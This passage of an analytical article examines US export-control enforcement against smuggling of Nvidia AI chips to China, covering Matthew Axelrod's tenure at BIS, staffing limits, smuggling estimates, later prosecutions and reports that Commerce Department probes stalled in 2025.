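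Despite the lack of AI chip cases, at least one investigation began while Axelrod was in office. The Department of Justice (2026) says the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 into Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that bought Nvidia products, after noticing suspicious activity. BIS agents did not inspect the company until June 2025, and the criminal investigation was still going on in November 2026. If that pace is typical, a case that began after the October 2022 controls could easily have outlasted Axelrod's time in office.

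It is harder to tell how much of his staff's time went to AI chips. He said the share of cases involving a priority technology, user or use rose from 70% to more than 85% in his last full fiscal year. But that figure could include cases about ordinary electronics for Russian missiles as well as cases about H100s. A breakdown by technology and country would show whether the priority he described in Los Angeles had changed what his agents worked on.

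### Japan, South Korea and the transit countries

Axelrod argued in Toronto that one country's controls achieve little if buyers can get the same technology elsewhere. He found other governments hard to persuade. In May 2023 he said export enforcement was new to many of them and they were not naturally inclined to limit what their own companies could sell.

One result of his efforts was the Disruptive Technology Protection Network, through which American, Japanese and South Korean enforcement agencies share information and methods. The three countries' leaders announced it at Camp David in August 2023, and officials launched it in Washington in April 2024. By December 2024 Axelrod was reporting regular meetings, but he named no case that had come out of them.

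Japan and South Korea have large semiconductor industries, so the network could help protect chipmaking technology from theft. It seems less useful against AI chip smugglers, who need a country where they can receive servers and send them on. In the Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested* (2025), prosecutors alleged a route through Malaysia, and Megaspeed is based in Singapore. Axelrod said in January 2023 that BIS was working to coordinate with both governments, but neither was among those he listed in December 2024 as having signed new enforcement agreements with BIS.

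### The Strike Force after January 2025

On 5 February 2025, her first day as Trump's attorney general, Pam Bondi ordered an end to Task Force KleptoCapture, which enforced sanctions on Russia, according to the Cyprus Mail's *Trump administration disbands task force targeting Russian oligarchs* (2025). KleptoCapture had worked with the Strike Force on all seven of its first Russian cases. Bondi also disbanded the National Security Division's Corporate Enforcement Unit and changed the focus of the division's export control section, according to White & Case's *DOJ implements major changes to national security priorities*.

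Despite these changes, the Strike Force was still operating in September 2025, according to the New York Law Journal, and had received credit that April for charges over parts for Iranian drones. The journal also quoted an observer at a BIS conference who described enforcement against China as "hot, Russia not so much".

The Justice Department has since announced large AI chip cases without mentioning the Strike Force. The March 2026 announcement about the dummy servers and the November 2026 statement on Megaspeed both omit it. The department credited the dummy-server investigation to the FBI, BIS and its National Security Division, three of the agencies that formed the Strike Force in 2023.

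## Was enforcement on this scale enough to stop chip smuggling?

In his December 2024 speech, Axelrod asked his audience to compare the more than 32 million dual-use exports in 2021 with his staff of about 150 agents. That is roughly 213,000 exports per agent, or 850 every working day. He also had about 40 analysts, and 11 officers abroad. According to Alan Estevez, who headed BIS at the time, Axelrod often said that Homeland Security Investigations had more agents in Tampa, Florida, than he had in the entire world (Estevez, 2024, *Keynote Remarks BIS Update Conference 2024*).

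These numbers explain why Axelrod had to prioritize, but they don't measure how much diversion he missed. BIS received only about 40,000 licence applications a year, so most of the 32 million exports probably needed no licence and gave agents no reason to look at them. AI chips are also easier to monitor than the total suggests, because Nvidia designs most of them and a fairly small group of server makers builds them into machines. But the total covers only exports from the United States, not the re-exports that smugglers rely on, such as the trading company's shipment to Shenzhen. Even with twice as many agents, BIS could miss just as many chips if nobody went back to check the warehouse.

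### Asking for more

At a September 2024 event held by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Axelrod said he wanted more officers overseas and better software for spotting suspicious shipments, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Wish List Includes More Agents Overseas, Better Analytical Tools, Official Says*. BIS had no officer in South America, for example. Better software would save his existing staff time, but it was expensive, and he said "the trick is funding."

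Congress had turned down BIS's recent requests. Estevez said that BIS's budget for core export control work had been essentially flat since 2010 after adjusting for inflation, while exports that needed a licence had grown by about 126% since 2014. The enforcement staff were using a computer system from 2008.

Axelrod argued that his office returned more to the Treasury in fines than it cost. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, put BIS's enforcement budget for 2024 at $55 million. Seagate alone was paying $60 million a year, so the claim holds for Axelrod's half of the bureau, although it depends heavily on one company. The claim is a weaker argument for spending money on smuggling cases, because BIS can collect a large fine only from a solvent company within reach of American law, and a shell company in Malaysia may have no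 assets by the time agents find it.

Axelrod needed people most in Asia. Grunewald and Fist counted six export control officers for East, South and Southeast Asia, one of whom covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. BIS reportedly had two Mandarin speakers on its staff in May 2024.

### What his own figures counted

Without more money, Axelrod tried to direct his existing staff better. He changed every manager's annual performance plan to measure how closely the field office's cases, or the analysts' leads, matched his priorities. By his last full fiscal year, more than 85% of cases and over 95% of leads matched them. He also reported how many marked bank reports his analysts had acted on and how many licence applications BIS could now screen.

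All of these figures measure the office's activity, and none measures how many chips it stopped. An office can raise its share of priority cases just by dropping other cases. Analysts counted a bank report as acted on once they had used it for a new lead, an existing case or a proposed Entity List addition, whatever the result.

Estevez said that BIS agents had detained 559 shipments bound for Russia, worth over $284 million, between the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 and the end of 2023. He gave no equivalent figure for chips bound for China.

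### The Senate staff report

Nine days after Axelrod's speech, Democratic staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published the results of a 15-month inquiry. *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024) called export enforcement "inadequate at every level". The staff partly blamed Congress, and agreed that BIS had too little money for end-use checks and modern computer systems.

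They also blamed BIS for not using the powers it had. It had not required chip companies to include anything specific in their compliance programmes or to have outsiders review them. It had not charged enough companies with "knowing" violations, even when they had ignored warning signs. And it had said that fines needed to be larger but had not imposed larger ones.

The last two criticisms apply directly to Axelrod, who was responsible for penalties. The staff's criticism of fines was fair at the time, since Seagate's was still the only very large penalty of his tenure. Compulsory compliance programmes would probably have needed a new regulation, which he could not have written alone. But the proposal challenges his whole approach, because he relied on publicity and the threat of fines to make companies check their customers, while the staff wanted BIS to require those checks.

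The inquiry is less useful as evidence about AI chips because it focused on four manufacturers whose ordinary components kept turning up in Russian weapons. For China, the staff relied largely on a New York Times investigation that had found banned chips widely available there. In response, a Commerce Department spokesperson pointed to a decade of stagnant budgets and said BIS worked "diligently around the clock" (Madhani and Boak, 2024, *The U.S. is failing to block China and Russia from accessing advanced computer chips*).

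### How many chips got through?

Grunewald and Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. Their paper was published by the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank.

Grunewald and Fist modelled two smuggling routes. In the first, many sellers bring in fairly small batches through shell companies. Reporters had found about 70 sellers advertising banned Nvidia chips in China and had verified 25. Grunewald and Fist assumed that the true number was between 38 and 150, and that each sold an average of 17 to 1,000 chips a month. In the second route, cloud computing companies in South and Southeast Asia buy chips openly and send some of them to China. The model allowed for one to ten such companies, each buying 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40% to 99% of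 them.

Grunewald and Fist gave a 75% chance that smugglers used only the first route on a large scale, a 20% chance that they used both, and a 5% chance that the whole framework was wrong. They then ran the model many times, drawing different values from these ranges.

The result depends heavily on how many chips a typical seller sold. If 75 sellers each sold 130 chips a month, the total for the year would be 117,000, not far below the median. At 17 a month, it would be about 15,000. The news reports that Grunewald and Fist collected suggested an average of about 200 chips per seller per year, close to the lower rate, but they also described single orders of 2,000 or more. The paper acknowledges that reporters are more likely to hear about large orders, and that the model focuses on how smuggling could succeed rather than how it could fail.

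So the median is an informed guess, and the true figure could be several times smaller. But even 10,000 smuggled chips would be a serious failure for the controls.

Journalists at The Information uncovered an order that shows the kind of scheme his officers faced. A company in eastern China wanted about 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million. A broker in Malaysia helped it set up a local shell company with its own website, and rented space in a data centre to hold the chips in case Nvidia's staff came to inspect them. The chips went to China some weeks later.

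The estimate also makes the 32 million exports look less daunting. AI servers typically hold eight chips, so 140,000 chips would fill 17,500 servers. Even if each server had left the United States in its own shipment, those shipments would make up only about one in 1,800 exports. Investigators had to identify a small number of very valuable shipments, and a tip from a server maker could help them do that more than many extra agents could.

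Smuggling was also only one source of China's computing power. The median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about 10% of the capacity for training AI models that China acquired in 2024, with a range of 1% to 40%. Much of the rest came from Huawei's chips and Nvidia's H20s. Axelrod's agents could not stop the H20 sales because they were still legal.

### The cases that came later

Prosecutors have brought several AI chip cases since Axelrod left, some of them over conduct alleged to have taken place while he was in office. The two Chinese nationals arrested in 2025 over the alleged route through Malaysia are accused of illegal exports between October 2022 and July 2025, a period that includes almost all of his tenure after the chip controls began.

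On 8 December 2025 the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, which it said had shut down a smuggling ring that handled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, according to a congressional letter from the Office of Rep. Amo. A Texas businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company had pleaded guilty that October, according to the Justice Department. Their exports and attempted exports ran from October 2024 to May 2025, so only the first few months fell within Axelrod's term. At the price per chip in the Malaysian order, $160 million would buy about 3,200 chips, or roughly 2% of the median estimate for 2024.

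The March 2026 case over dummy servers involves machines made by Super Micro, an American company. Prosecutors have charged three people and date the alleged scheme to 2024 and 2025, so part of it would also fall within Axelrod's term, though the allegations are still unproven. In a letter to the Commerce Department that month, published by the Senate Banking Committee, senators argued that Nvidia could not delegate its duty to check customers. They cited BIS guidance that "self-blinding", or avoiding bad news about a customer, does not protect a company from liability.

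These cases show that smugglers were active while Axelrod was in office. But they are a poor basis for comparing him with his successors, because a case that prosecutors announce in 2026 may have started with a lead from 2024.

Prosecutors have also had to deal with President Trump's decision in December 2025, the month of the Gatekeeper announcement, to allow sales of the H200 to China. Aaron Zelinsky, a former national security prosecutor, said the government was "sending mixed messages" about the importance of the controls, in Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial*. The judge in a Houston smuggling case ordered the Justice Department to produce internal records on Trump's chip deals. He withdrew the order in June 2026 and delayed the trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026).

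Axelrod had already criticized the 2025 deal that gave the government a share of Nvidia's H20 sales. He called such revenue-sharing "a sharp departure" from past practice in Gibson Dunn's *Matt Axelrod and Christopher Timura Discuss the Commerce Department's Use of Revenue-Sharing* (2025). In his view, an export should be judged by whether it endangers national security, regardless of any payment to the government. He was commenting on licensing, which he had never controlled. But revenue-sharing matters for enforcement too, because a jury may find it harder to see the danger in a smuggled chip if the government has been taking a share of legal sales.

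### More agents, more cases?

Since leaving office, Axelrod has mostly talked about resources. In April 2025 he said that BIS clearly intended to pursue violators aggressively, but he was less sure that it had the money and staff to do so after funding cuts and departures (Gibson Dunn's *Partner Matthew Axelrod Says BIS Will Continue to Pursue Companies* (2025)). The next month he described a "tension" between the administration's wish for tough enforcement and its focus on cutting costs (Gibson Dunn's *Partner Matthew Axelrod Interviewed About the Ties Between the Bureau of Industry* (2025)).

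Axelrod now represents companies that BIS may investigate, which gives him mixed incentives. His clients would presumably prefer fewer investigations, but more investigations bring his firm more work. But he held the same view on staffing when he was in government.

BIS was still a small agency a year into Trump's second term, with about 500 staff according to Timura and Toussaint (2026) in *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up*. They wrote that a series of longtime officials had left and that new regulations were coming out more slowly. Timura is a partner at Axelrod's firm.

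The Commerce Department then requested nearly $152 million for the fiscal year beginning in October 2026 to add 290 enforcement agents and 23 support specialists, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). That increase alone is almost three times the entire enforcement budget for 2024. Together with the 150 agents of Axelrod's time, the new agents would bring the total to about 440. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that fines would cover the cost of the agents, the same argument Axelrod had made in 2024.

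Axelrod welcomed the hiring plans that April. "More agents means more investigations, which ultimately means more enforcement actions," he said in Gibson Dunn's *Matt Axelrod Speaks to GIR About BIS Hiring Spree* (2026).

Axelrod had always wanted to do more than investigate. In office he used speeches, guidance and visits to nearly 6,000 companies to prevent violations that his agents would never have found. The current administration seems to be putting less into prevention. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* reports that penalties are rising while government training and outreach have slowed. Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, also describes a department that stresses enforcement and engages less with industry. Larger fines may scare companies into checking their customers, but small exporters still have to learn what to check.

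### Cases that stalled at Commerce

Axelrod's simple math assumes that officials will let agents finish the cases they open. In late 2026, journalists reported that officials at the Commerce Department had not done so in 2025.

BIS began investigating Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, in 2024. *Nvidia supplier Megaspeed under U.S. scrutiny for China ties* (2025) reported that the inquiry was still active in October 2025. On 9 November 2026, the New York Times, quoted in Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026), reported that it had stopped suddenly late in 2025. According to Newsweek, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing on 3 December that the company had complied with export controls. Newsweek also reported that a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

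Later that November, former officials alleged in CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* that the department under Lutnick had failed to act on evidence of chip smuggling, and complained of "chaos" and "micromanaging". On 3 December, CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* reported that dozens of investigations into alleged transfers of Nvidia chips to China had almost stopped in 2025. Investigators were so frustrated by interference from Lutnick and others that they began passing cases to the FBI, according to the extracts in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026).

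Earlier in the year, the department had described its work very differently. In February David Peters, who now holds Axelrod's old job, told a House committee that the government was stepping up its efforts against chip smuggling (Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026)). In April Lutnick called BIS "the frontline" in keeping the best American chips from China. He is due to testify about Nvidia on 17 December.

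The accounts come mostly from former officials, some of whom may have left on bad terms. A senior official can also have good reasons to stop a weak case, but it would be surprising if dozens of cases were all weak. The claim that investigators turned to the FBI also fits the Justice Department's continuing criminal investigation of Megaspeed.

If the accounts are accurate, political will limited enforcement more than staffing did in 2025, because BIS had enough agents to open dozens of chip cases but its leaders kept them from going further. No similar accounts have emerged from Axelrod's time. The lack of chip prosecutions under him probably had more to do with the small staff, the demands of the Russia cases and the years that a smuggling investigation takes. More money would have helped with at least the staffing and the Russia caseload. It is much less clear that 290 more agents would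 have saved the cases that stalled after he left.
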